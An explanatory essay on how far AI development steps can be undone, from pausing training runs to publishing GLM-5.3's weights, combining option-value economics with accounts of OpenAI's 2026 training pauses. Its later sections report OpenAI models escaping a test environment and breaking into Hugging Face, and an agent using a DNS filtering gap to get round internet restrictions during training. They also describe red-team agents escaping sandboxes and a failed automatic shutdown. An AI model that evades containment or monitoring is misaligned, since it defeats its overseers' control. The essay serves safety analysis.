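# How far AI development decisions can be undone, from pausing a training run to releasing weights

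## What it means to undo a decision in AI development

A decision in AI development is reversible to the degree that people can restore the situation that existed before it. A company can pause a training run and resume it later, or shut down a service that runs on its own machines, but once it has published a model's weights, it cannot retrieve the copies that other people have downloaded. Being able to undo a decision is useful because developers often act before they know exactly what they have built.

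### One model from training to release

GLM-5.3, a model launched in August 2026, illustrates most of the steps. It comes from Z.ai, the international brand of the Chinese company Zhipu, and TechNode (2026) described it as an update for programming, long tasks and cybersecurity. Like other current language models, GLM-5.3 is a neural network, a program that passes data through layers of simple connected units. The numbers that express the strength of each connection are the model's *weights*. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, according to the document that accompanies it, Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3*. Nearly all the parameters in such a network are weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

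A *training run* is the computation that produces or changes a model's weights. In its first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network very large amounts of text or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. GLM-5, an earlier model in the same family, was pre-trained on 28.5 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), according to an announcement on Business Wire.

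Pre-training produces a base model, which the developer then refines in post-training. One post-training method is *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts a task and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a good result. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists RL on long tasks among the techniques behind GLM-5.3 and its predecessor, GLM-5.2. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the developer, Z.ai, also had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

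GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, and Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training. Reusing a model this way requires a saved copy, called a *checkpoint*, which often includes the data needed to continue training from that point. A developer that keeps a checkpoint can return to it and train the model differently.

The second round of training surprised Z.ai, which wrote in the model card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.2 had scored 24.4 on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can work out attacks on real software flaws, and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4. Z.ai made these measurements itself, but a company has little reason to exaggerate a surprise that obliges it to delay its own product.

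A developer can use or share a model in several ways. *Internal deployment* is use by the company that built the model, for example to write code or do research, whether or not the company ever releases it. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know little about such use. *API access* is use over a network while the weights stay on machines the provider controls (an API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another). API customers usually reach a larger system, with filters and other software around the model, and the provider can change those parts without changing the weights. *Open weights* are weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download, run and alter. Most such releases leave out the training data and code, so the term "open source" fits them badly.

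Z.ai took GLM-5.3 through these forms of access in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that vetted security partners first examined the model in controlled settings, broader access and the API followed, and the weights came last. Some of the framework's contributors work at Z.ai, so this is partly the company's own account, though press reports agree with its outline. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Z.ai presented the model on 14 August, held back the weights expressly to strengthen the safeguards, and had put them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, by 28 August.

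### Four questions about undoing

Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time flows in one direction. In that strict sense, pausing a training run is as irreversible as releasing weights, so the term can't distinguish between them. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, more usefully defines reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". He treats it as a matter of degree, running from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end.

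Verbruggen leaves the crucial terms to be specified case by case. For a step in AI development, four questions do that work:

1. Can the developer restore the earlier technical state?
2. Can it recover every copy of what it has handed out or lost?
3. Can anyone undo the effects on the outside world?
4. What does undoing cost, and who must agree to it?

Technical state is whether the old version of the files, machines and services still exists and runs. Copies matter because weights are data, which someone can copy without removing the original. A developer can therefore have its own files intact and still have lost control of the model. Outside effects are whatever people have done, learned or built with the model in the meantime.

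Undoing a decision can take time and money and mean lost business. It can also require other people's consent, which is often the harder part. A provider that finds a fault in a model on its own servers can install the correction for all users at once. After a release of weights, as Tse and colleagues observe, a correction works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. Even if the correction is free and technically perfect, the old version will keep running wherever someone prefers it.

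A developer can restore its own technical state without reversing the effects of its decision. Suppose a customer uses an API to ask a model how to break into a hospital's computers, the safeguards fail, and the customer follows the answer and copies the patient records. When the provider finds out, it switches off the API. The service is now down, as it was before launch, and the weights never left the provider's control. But the intruder still has the records and knows the method, so switching off the API only prevents further such requests to that provider.

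The hospital case also shows that whether a decision can be undone depends on whose situation we consider. The provider could stop offering the API, but the effects on patients could not be undone. A developer that calls a decision reversible usually means that it can reverse its own part, which may be true even if other people are left with lasting effects.

### Harm, repair and cost

Irreversibility alone is not a reason to object to a decision. GLM-5.2 already had open weights when a breach involving OpenAI's models struck Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Axios, Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate after safeguards on US frontier models blocked that use. Z.ai could not have withdrawn GLM-5.2 by then, and Hugging Face was better off for it. Open weights also let researchers inspect a model directly and let people adapt it to languages that commercial developers neglect.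 A service that its provider can switch off at any moment may still do serious damage while it is running.

The word "irreversible" often carries a warning as well as a description, and the two are easily confused. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) reviews how environmental researchers use the word and finds that it has normative as well as descriptive aspects. Philosophers who defend caution tend to apply it only to some irreversible losses. Kai Spiekermann's chapter *Irreversible Loss* (2022) gives three reasons for avoiding some of them, which are to keep options open under uncertainty, to preserve goods that people care about beyond their own lives, and to meet possible duties to future generations. Each reason needs a further premise about what people stand to lose. Sunstein similarly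 separates option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, from the concern that a particular thing is unique and irreplaceable. Publishing weights raises mainly the first concern, while erasing the last copy of a model may raise the second.

Repairing an effect means making up for it, which differs from undoing it because the effect has still occurred. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai has documented 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source software projects. When a program's maintainers learn of such a flaw, they can fix it, but they cannot make it secret again from anyone who already knew about it or reverse a break-in that happened before the fix. Similarly, a provider that compensates an injured customer does not undo the injury. Repair may still be all that anyone needs, and a society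 that repairs harm quickly can tolerate more decisions that it cannot undo.

How well a substitute makes up for a loss depends on what people valued in the original. Verbruggen names three variables that determine reversibility, which are how long the impacts last, the cost of revoking the decision, and substitutability. He links substitutability to how much people care about strict identity or function. A company that loses a model and trains another of equal ability has recovered the function. This is nearly full recovery for a business that sells translations, but it may be close to none for a researcher who was studying that particular model's behaviour.

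Finally, a low cost is neither necessary nor sufficient for a decision to be reversible. A provider can easily withdraw a model on which thousands of firms have built products, though it may lose a lot of money in refunds and broken contracts, as well as its customers' trust. A developer that has published a model's weights can delete its own download page for almost nothing, but the deletion has no effect on the copies that others hold. Cost is therefore relevant to reversibility only when paying it would restore the earlier situation.

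### Why time matters

Many steps can be reversed only for a while. Between 14 and 28 August, Z.ai could still have withheld GLM-5.3's weights, though doing so would have broken a promise. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged at the launch that it could not control how people modify or use the model after publication. In early September, *GLM-5.3* listed 410,074 downloads in the last month, three fine-tuned versions (copies that someone had trained further) and 37 quantizations, which store the weights less precisely so that the model needs less memory. The number of separate holders may be lower than the number of downloads, but even a small fraction of that number would be too many to trace.

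Copying is the most visible way a decision becomes irreversible, but learning can also make it so, even without access to the weights. A reader who has understood a published method still understands it after the author withdraws the paper. Models can similarly acquire abilities through *distillation*, the training of one model on another's outputs. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which researchers fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by leading ones, and they note that distillation can spread abilities even from models with closed weights. If a provider closes its API after a month, some of the model's abilities may already have passed into a model that somebody else owns.

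Dependence gradually makes a decision harder to undo. When a company first uses its own model to write software, its engineers can go back to their old tools the next day. After a year, they may have reorganised their teams around the model, and customers may have done the same with the API. Withdrawing the model is still technically possible, but more people now have a reason to oppose it. In Verbruggen's terms, the decision has moved from flexibility to rigidity, even though nobody made a further decision.

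The effects of a disclosure occasionally fade with time, even though the disclosure itself has not been undone. A stolen password becomes useless once the owner changes it, and a method of attack matters less after most users have patched the flaw. The assessment should therefore include how long the effects of a decision will last. A developer that wants to rely on them fading needs to know this when it makes the decision, but at that point it can generally only guess.

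### The actions to compare

The decisions considered here include pausing a training run, which stops the computation and leaves open whether to resume it. Developers also decide whether to keep, restore or delete saved models. They may use a model internally, offer it through an API to selected partners or to the public, publish the methods they used to make it, or release its weights. Creating a capable model is also included, because an intruder or insider may copy weights that the developer never meant to publish.

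The literature on model release suggests one way to order at least some of these actions, by openness. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access. At the first, nobody outside the company can interact with the model. At the second, outsiders can use it through a single application, at the third through an API, and at the fourth through an API that also lets them fine-tune it. At the fifth, they can download the weights. At the last two, the developer also releases the training data and code, first with restrictions on use and then without.

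Some steps between levels reduce a developer's control more than others. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary at the public release of weights. Before that point, the developer can update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down. Afterwards, it can do none of this to copies that others hold. Tse and colleagues describe the same boundary as one-way, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

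Who gets access matters as well as what kind. Z.ai kept the weights both when it gave vetted partners access and when it later opened its API to customers, but a developer can more easily find out what a few known partners did with the model's answers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. A temporary restriction keeps the choice about wider access open only until its end date, while a standing one does so for as long as the company maintains it and the weights stay secure.

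Even with these refinements, ranking decisions by openness does not rank them by reversibility. Zhang's list of retained powers concerns future use, so it answers the question about technical state but leaves the hospital's records unchanged. Pausing a training run changes nobody's access. Publishing a method does not give anyone the weights, but readers cannot return what they have learned. Deletion fits the scale worst. Erasing every copy of an unpublished model is entirely closed, since outsiders have no access before or after. The developer can pay for a new training run, and the new model may do the same work, but it is not guaranteed to have the same weights or behave in the same way.

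## Why a step that can be undone needs less evidence than one that cannot

A developer usually knows more about a new model three months after training ends than on the day it ends. If it waits those months before publishing the weights, it can use what it has learned to decide whether to publish them at all, whereas it cannot undo an immediate release. Waiting therefore has an extra value, which economists worked out in the 1970s for decisions about land.

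Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, addressed a complaint that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain effects as certain. Claude Henry published a closely related argument the same year and called its conclusion the irreversibility effect. According to the summary in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002), both arguments conclude that someone considering an all-or-nothing, irreversible investment has a reason to delay if they may learn more about its benefits, even if delaying brings some loss. This reason is not always decisive, because the losses from delay can exceed the value of the knowledge gained.

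### Quasi-option value

The extra value is called *quasi-option value*. The OECD, which advises governments on economic policy, describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) defines it exactly, using a model of a tract of wild land over two periods. A planner can develop the land now, later or never, but cannot restore it afterwards. The planner knows what development would bring in the first period, but the benefits in the second period depend on an unknown quantity, θ, such as the usefulness of a plant that grows there.

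Suppose the planner leaves the land alone in the first period. Let B(0, θ) be the second-period benefit of continuing to preserve it, B(1, θ) the second-period benefit of developing it, and E the expected value, which is the average over all possible values of θ weighted by their probabilities. Then:

QOV = E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

In the first term, the planner learns θ and then picks the better use of the land. In the second, the planner picks the use that looks better on average without learning θ. The first term is never smaller, because a planner who knows θ can always make the same choice as one who does not. This holds even if the planner has no dislike of risk and cares only about averages.

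Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the formula with a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, and might give farmers a perennial crop. Their figures are partly hypothetical. They assume a 25 per cent chance that preserving the land brings any benefit, against 90 per cent for developing it. The expected future benefits are $0.763 billion from preservation and $3.111 billion from development. Even so, the quasi-option value is $0.328 billion. A planner who ignored the chance to learn more later would develop the land if development had any advantage in current benefits, while one who considered it would require an advantage of more than $328 million.

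The proof relies on two restrictions that matter for AI. The planner must develop either everything or nothing, and what the planner learns does not depend on whether development has begun.

A positive quasi-option value is also not enough to justify waiting. Under the full rule in *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013), the decision-maker should act now only if the expected gain from acting now instead of never exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to act later without having learned anything.

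### Investment under uncertainty

Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), applied similar reasoning to firms deciding when to buy equipment, hire workers or develop products. They compare an opportunity to invest with a call option, a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that invests uses up its option and can't use it later, when it knows more.

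*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) works through Dixit and Pindyck's best-known example. A factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget per period, which sells for 200 today. Next period the price will either rise to 300 or fall to 100, with equal probability, and then stay there forever. With interest at 10 per cent, building the factory now is worth 600. Waiting one period and building only if the price has risen is worth 773, so the firm should wait even though the project already looks profitable.

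The example also gives different values for two measures that are both called "option value". Dixit and Pindyck's is 173, the difference between 773 and 600. The quasi-option value is 227, because it compares waiting and learning with waiting and learning nothing, which is worth 545. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two measures were equivalent, but Traeger credits Mensink and Requate with showing in 2005 that they differ. Quasi-option value measures what learning adds to a delay. Dixit and Pindyck's measure also deducts what the delay costs, so the firm should wait whenever it is positive.

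### An invented release decision

Suppose a developer has a model that is safe with probability 0.8 and harmful with probability 0.2. Releasing it is worth +10 if it is safe and −30 if it is harmful. Waiting lowers the payoff by 1 but reveals whether the model is safe, and the developer then releases it only if it is. These numbers are invented.

| Choice | If the model is safe | If the model is harmful | Expected value |
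|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way back | +10 | −30 | 2 |
| Wait, then decide | +9 | −1 | 7 |
| Release now, withdraw if harmful | +10 | −3 | 7.4 |

Waiting is better than releasing the model now by 5, even though releasing now has a positive expected value and a simple cost-benefit comparison would favour it. Before subtracting the cost of waiting, an informed decision is worth 8 and an uninformed one 2. The quasi-option value is the difference, 6, and the developer should accept any delay that costs less than this.

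In the last row, the developer can withdraw a harmful release after a loss of 3. Releasing now is then worth 7.4, which is better than waiting. Learning the truth beforehand would add only 0.6, so a delay is worth accepting only if it loses no more than 0.6, down from 6. This change comes entirely from being able to withdraw the model, since the model is as likely to be harmful as before and the developer has no new evidence about it.

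We can use the same numbers to work out how much evidence of safety each kind of release needs. Releasing now beats waiting when the chance of harm, multiplied by the loss the developer could not avoid, is less than what it would lose by waiting. If waiting would lose it 1, the developer can tolerate a chance of harm of up to 1 in 30, or about 3 per cent, for an irreversible release with an unavoidable loss of 30, and up to 1 in 3 for a reversible release with an unavoidable loss of 3. A developer that ignored the option of waiting, and compared releasing now only with never releasing, would accept an irreversible release at any risk below 25 per cent.

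### From option value to unequal bars

Advocates of caution can turn this reasoning into an argument about developers in general. It has four premises:

1. A developer that stops can start again.
2. A developer that proceeds cannot take the step back.
3. People will learn more about the risk in the meantime.
4. The delay costs less than the knowledge is worth.

If all four hold, modest evidence of danger is enough to justify stopping, while proceeding requires strong evidence of safety. The developer applies the same standard to both choices, comparing one estimate of the risk with one threshold, but the threshold is so low that even a small doubt about safety puts the estimate above it.

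Stopping is not always easy to undo. A company's funding may run out or its staff may leave, and a restriction meant to be temporary may outlast the reasons for it. Waiting can be the better choice even when this risk is substantial. Suppose that the invented developer might lose the chance to release its model altogether if it waits. Waiting is still better than an irreversible release as long as the probability of that loss is below 62.5 per cent. In practice, how hard it is to resume work depends on what the developer has stopped.

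Whether proceeding can be undone varies more from step to step. Even a release that the developer can withdraw needs less evidence only if the developer notices the harm in time. Otherwise it suffers the full loss of 30. The developer would have to catch a harmful model about 93 per cent of the time for releasing now to be better than waiting. If losses before withdrawal, such as the stolen hospital records, came to more than 5 instead of 3, waiting would again be the better choice, even with perfect detection.

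The invented example also assumes that waiting reveals everything, which no real test does. Waiting before an irreversible release can be justified by much less information. If the delay had only a 1 in 6 chance of revealing the truth, and otherwise taught the developer nothing, waiting and releasing now would be equally good. Any higher chance favours waiting. But someone has to study the model during the delay, or the pause has no quasi-option value.

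It is less clear that developers can learn what they need without proceeding. Fisher and Hanemann could reasonably assume that researchers would learn about a wild plant whether or not anyone developed its habitat. But some facts about an AI model emerge only when people use it, and if waiting teaches the developer nothing, it has only disadvantages. This is a reason to prefer small, reversible steps, such as Z.ai's early access for vetted partners, over doing nothing, because the developer can learn from use while it still has a choice.

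The argument justifies delaying a large change only if people can use the delay to learn something that would change their decision. Critics can also object that, applied to every large change in history, the argument would have justified delaying the steam engine, but it is doubtful that people at the time could have learned anything of that kind by waiting. The objection is valid against anyone who treats the size of a change as sufficient reason to wait.

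Each extra month of delay is justified only if its benefit outweighs the harm of waiting. Testing may reveal a lot in the first month and very little in the sixth, so the reasoning that justified the pause will eventually justify ending it. Withholding a useful model also harms people it would have helped, as GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face after its breach. Waiting also has less benefit if another developer might cause the same harm anyway, though in the invented example it still beats an irreversible release until the probability of that reaches about 83 per cent.

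These margins are wide because the example makes the harm three times as large as the benefit. If the harm were 5 instead of 30, releasing now would be worth 7, the same as waiting. If it were 1,000, the developer could tolerate a risk of only 1 in 1,000. Two people can therefore agree on all the test results and on the chance of harm, yet disagree about whether to release a model because they disagree about how bad the harm would be, which option value does not settle.

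### When learning does not favour flexibility

Expecting to learn more does not always make it best to keep options open. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, studied how someone's first decision changes when they expect better information before the next one. For an all-or-nothing choice, he confirmed that the prospect of better information can only discourage the irreversible option. He found the same for a planner deciding how much farmland to pave over for highways.

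Epstein's savings example gave a different result. A person spreads their wealth over three periods and learns something about the return on savings before the second decision about how much to save. Because money spent can't be recovered, the person has a reason to spend less at first and keep more to invest once the news arrives. But better information also makes the person richer on average later, which is a reason to spend more now. Which effect is stronger depends on the person's relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly they avoid gambles with a given share of their wealth. He showed that the prospect of better information increases early saving if this measure is below 1, reduces it if it is above 1 and has no effect if it is exactly 1.

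He found a similar ambiguity for a firm that must order machinery before it knows the price of its product but can choose its workforce after getting some news about that price. When the firm expects to learn more from the news, it orders less machinery if workers can easily replace machines, but may order more if they cannot.

Narain and colleagues reply that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than Epstein's results suggest. They show that the conditions later economists considered necessary for the effect are only sufficient, so the effect can occur without them. They also define the effect differently: the prospect of learning should move the first choice closer to whichever option leaves the most room for later decisions, and that option can vary with the details of the problem. They argue that Epstein's firm is not an exception under this definition. The dispute is therefore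 partly about what counts as flexible, and the firm orders the same machinery under either definition.

Narain and colleagues accept two exceptions as real but think they are probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the irreversibility effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. This fits Epstein's result for savings, because high risk aversion and this unwillingness occur together in his model.

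The dispute matters most to AI developers when they are deciding how much to do, such as how many customers to admit or how much computing power to commit. In these cases, expecting to learn more later does not necessarily favour the smaller amount. Publishing weights is much closer to all or nothing, because a single download can be copied any number of times. The least disputed version of the theory, which covers all-or-nothing decisions, therefore applies to the step that is hardest to reverse.

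### Irreversible losses on both sides

Preventing harm can also involve costs that nobody can recover. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, gives the example of power companies that have to install scrubbers, which clean the smoke from burning coal. If the pollution turns out to be less harmful than people feared, the companies do not get their money back. Waiting preserves the option not to spend it, which is a reason to delay, but the permanent damage that pollution can do to an ecosystem is a reason to act sooner.

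Pindyck's basic model shows how strong the case for postponing a costly policy can be. In the model, a government can permanently end emissions at a cost it cannot recover, and the harm done by each unit of pollution changes unpredictably. The more unpredictable the harm, the higher it must be before the government should act. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, annual volatility of 20 per cent and no expected trend, the threshold is twice as high as in an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits.

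Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analyses the tension between emitting less in case the damage is permanent and investing less in pollution control in case the equipment is wasted. Pindyck reports that Kolstad had earlier found, in a three-period model, that faster learning lowers first-period emissions if the policy has no sunk cost. If part of the cost is sunk, uncertainty can raise or lower early emissions.

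A developer that stops work for a month but keeps its staff and machines has far fewer sunk costs of this kind than one that sells its data centre. The argument for requiring less evidence therefore applies much more strongly to a stop the developer can lift than to a permanent one. Abandoning a line of research for good would also need strong evidence, because the developer would give up the chance to respond to later discoveries.

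Sunstein observes that every loss is in some sense irreversible, which raises a broader objection. Suppose a model would help chemists find a drug, and a year's pause delays the discovery by a year. Patients who die during that year will not benefit when the pause ends. If stopping and proceeding both cause irreversible losses, a rule that prefers reversible steps seems to give no guidance.

One reply, based on the two-period model, is to separate lost benefits from lost choices. A planner who leaves the land undeveloped for a year permanently loses that year's income from development, and the decision formula includes that loss. But the planner can still choose either use the following year, whereas developing the land removes one of the choices. For the pause, the deaths count as losses from waiting, while quasi-option value measures the benefit of still being able to decide.

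This reply makes the comparison coherent but doesn't show that waiting is better. In the invented example, if the benefits lost during the delay came to more than 6, the developer should release the model even though it could never undo the release. A delay can also remove choices, for instance if a rival's product becomes the standard and nobody will adopt a later one. The developer then has to compare the choices it would lose by waiting with those it would lose by proceeding, even if one of the steps is called "reversible".

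### Patches and pivots

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) uses option theory to explain when AI companies release new products. It starts from a pattern of long quiet periods, bursts of small updates and occasional major changes. The small updates, or *patches*, such as fine-tuning and price changes, are cheap and easy to reverse. The major changes, or *pivots*, such as new base models, cost more and are harder to reverse.

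In the model, a single number represents a company's technical position and reputation. It varies randomly over time, and only the company can see it. The company can pay for a patch or a pivot, each of which resets the number to a different level. It also chooses how often to publish imperfect measurements of performance and safety, and outsiders can see when it has paused publishing. A buyer adopts the product once public opinion of it is high enough.

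Buhai derives a simple policy from these assumptions. The company does nothing while the quantity stays within a range, patches at one end of the range and pivots at the other. It also briefly suspends publication around the points where it would otherwise be undecided between actions. Buhai proves that exactly one such policy exists among strategies that depend only on the current state. If a new owner could easily reverse a patch, the company's debts do not affect when it patches. Debt can distort the timing of pivots, but the lost value cannot exceed the cost of switching after a takeover.

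The theory predicts that companies publish less often and report less varied results shortly before a major release, and that both frequency and variety jump when the release happens. It also predicts that published results settle at different levels after patches and after pivots. Buhai explains how researchers could check these predictions against release notes and evaluation reports, but the work does not test them empirically.

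In this model, the company maximises its own value, and reversibility mainly concerns costs to the company and its owners. A pivot to a new base model may be expensive to reverse even if the weights never leave the company's servers. Publishing weights may cost the company almost nothing, although nobody can recover the copies. A company that followed Buhai's policy would delay a pivot to protect its own options, but would have no reason to delay a release to protect other people's.

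## Pausing a training run

A developer that pauses a training run stops the computation but keeps the files it needs to continue. This is technically routine, because chips and network links in a large cluster fail so often that developers must be able to restart runs anyway. Most of what a developer could lose by pausing lies outside the run, because rivals, staff and governments keep making decisions during the pause.

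### What the developer must save

At each training step, the network processes a batch of data, and a program called the *optimizer* changes every weight slightly to reduce the network's mistakes. Suppose a run stops after step 400,000. If it resumes perfectly, step 400,001 will change the weights exactly as it would have without the interruption. Resuming perfectly requires saving more than the weights, because most optimizers also use a record of earlier steps.

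Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight. Let g be the gradient, which measures how the network's error changes as that weight changes. With common settings, each step updates the averages m and v like this:

new m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × g

new v = 0.95 × old v + 0.05 × g²

For each weight, the Adam optimizer keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and a running average of the squared gradient, v. It moves the weight by an amount proportional to m ÷ √v, apart from small corrections. Using m smooths out the noise of single batches, and dividing by √v keeps weights with large gradients from moving too far. A developer that saved only the weights would have to restart both averages from zero, and the first steps after the pause would be erratic.

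These averages take up more room than the model. A model with 753 billion parameters, the size of GLM-5.3, needs about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes per weight. A common setup with Adam also stores the two averages and a more precise copy of the weights, each at four bytes per weight, which adds about 9 terabytes. A checkpoint for continuing the run is therefore seven times as large as a file for using the model.

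The developer also records how far the run has got through its data, so that the network doesn't see some documents twice or miss others when training resumes. It saves the run's place in the schedule that sets the size of the steps. A computer makes "random" choices, such as the order of the documents, with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The developer saves the seeds and the formula's current state so that the run can continue the same sequence.

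Even with all of this, the resumed run may differ slightly from what it would have been without the pause, because the order in which thousands of chips add up numbers varies, and this changes the rounding errors. In Verbruggen's terms, the developer recovers the function of the run but not its strict identity.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data by attempting tasks in *environments*, simulated workplaces such as a computer with a faulty program to repair, where a grader scores each attempt. To resume a paused run, the developer therefore also has to keep the versions of the environments and graders the run was using, and a record of which tasks the model has attempted. If the pause interrupts an attempt that takes hours, the simplest course is to discard it and start that task again. An environment that depends on a live website may be impossible to restore,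 because the website will have changed.

Pausing a training run loses whatever the machines computed after the last save. In a planned pause, the developer saves first and loses almost nothing. A sudden halt loses, on average, the work done in half the interval between saves, so a cluster of 50,000 chips that saves every hour would lose about 25,000 chip-hours. Saving more often reduces this loss but takes time. A standard approximation for the best interval is √(2CM), where C is the time a save takes and M is the average time between failures. If a save takes one minute and something fails every three hours, the developer should save about every 19 minutes. A developer that halts a run because the model has begun to misbehave may want to discard the most recent training and may deliberately go back to an earlier checkpoint.

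### OpenAI's pauses in July and August 2026

OpenAI paused parts of its research several times in 2026. The first pause came after its models escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, writes that the pause announced in August was the first time OpenAI had halted aspects of AI development over safety concerns.

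OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first halted some *inference*, which means running a model to get outputs from it. The halt covered frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Halting this inference also halts reinforcement learning that relies on such code execution or tools, because a model has to run to attempt its tasks. OpenAI restored a more limited and secure way to execute code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed each workload separately. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

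OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to extend its monitoring and to *red-team* its research environments (attack them to find weaknesses). It delayed its largest planned frontier RL run for longer, and in the meantime ran smaller training runs and evaluations to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour.

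That large run went ahead on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI had called the run "planned" on 18 August but wrote on 1 September that it had been "restarted", so it is unclear whether training had begun before the hold. If it had not, there was no partial training to save, and the hold only delayed the run.

OpenAI had another reason to stop work when it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. The company reported this in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, and wrote that it had reached the conclusion the night before. Critical is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on which safeguards dangerous capabilities require. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing internal activities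 that did not meet stricter security requirements, and that the framework required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

On 18 August, a "significant number" of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments. OpenAI was first moving safety and alignment work, which was the most likely to yield useful information during the delay. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

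Forlini reports that work on customer-facing products and other aspects of research continued throughout the RL pause. OpenAI later wrote that the pause "did not halt all research".

OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no amount. Experts told *Fortune*, which published Forlini's report, that the computing power used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate is for the investigation and is of little help in working out what the pause cost.

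The safeguards required for resuming also use computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much as the inference it monitors, though the share varies a great deal between workloads. At that rate, a workload that consists entirely of monitored inference and has a fixed supply of computing power would do about 83 per cent as much work as before. Over a year, this would be equivalent to losing 61 days, more than four times the length of the two-week pause.

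### The September pause

On 20 September an agent, a model that takes actions with tools, got around the restrictions on its internet access during an OpenAI training run. It had to answer a search question from a stored copy of the web. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which quotes OpenAI's incident report, the agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

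OpenAI stopped that run and afterwards paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming. The pause applied to internal research, so ChatGPT and the public API kept running, the newspaper Beijing Business Today (北京商报) reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

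TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown did not work. Staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped, and someone halted it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. In August, OpenAI had said that for alerts of the highest priority, it expected teams to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Even with good checkpoints, a developer can be slow to pause a run if the automatic shutdown fails and staff do not know who should stop it.

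News reports disagree about the date of the incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* puts it on 2 September. But The Tribune quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed RL training and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start of the pause on 20 September, the date in the incident report, so NDTV's date is probably missing a zero. OpenAI decided on the wider pause only after it had stopped the affected run, so other workloads may have been paused for less than 11 days.

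During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the configuration of OpenAI's own services. They used these to escape their *sandboxes* (isolated computing environments), move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a common data compression tool. Brotli's maintainers have since released corrected versions.

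Given these findings, an immediate restart would have put agents back into environments from which other agents could escape. The evidence that the repairs were sufficient is weaker because it comes mainly from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

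OpenAI deliberately resumed training under different conditions, without internet access and with new controls. In RL in particular, a developer that pauses because its environments are unsafe will change them before continuing, so the training conditions will differ after the pause.

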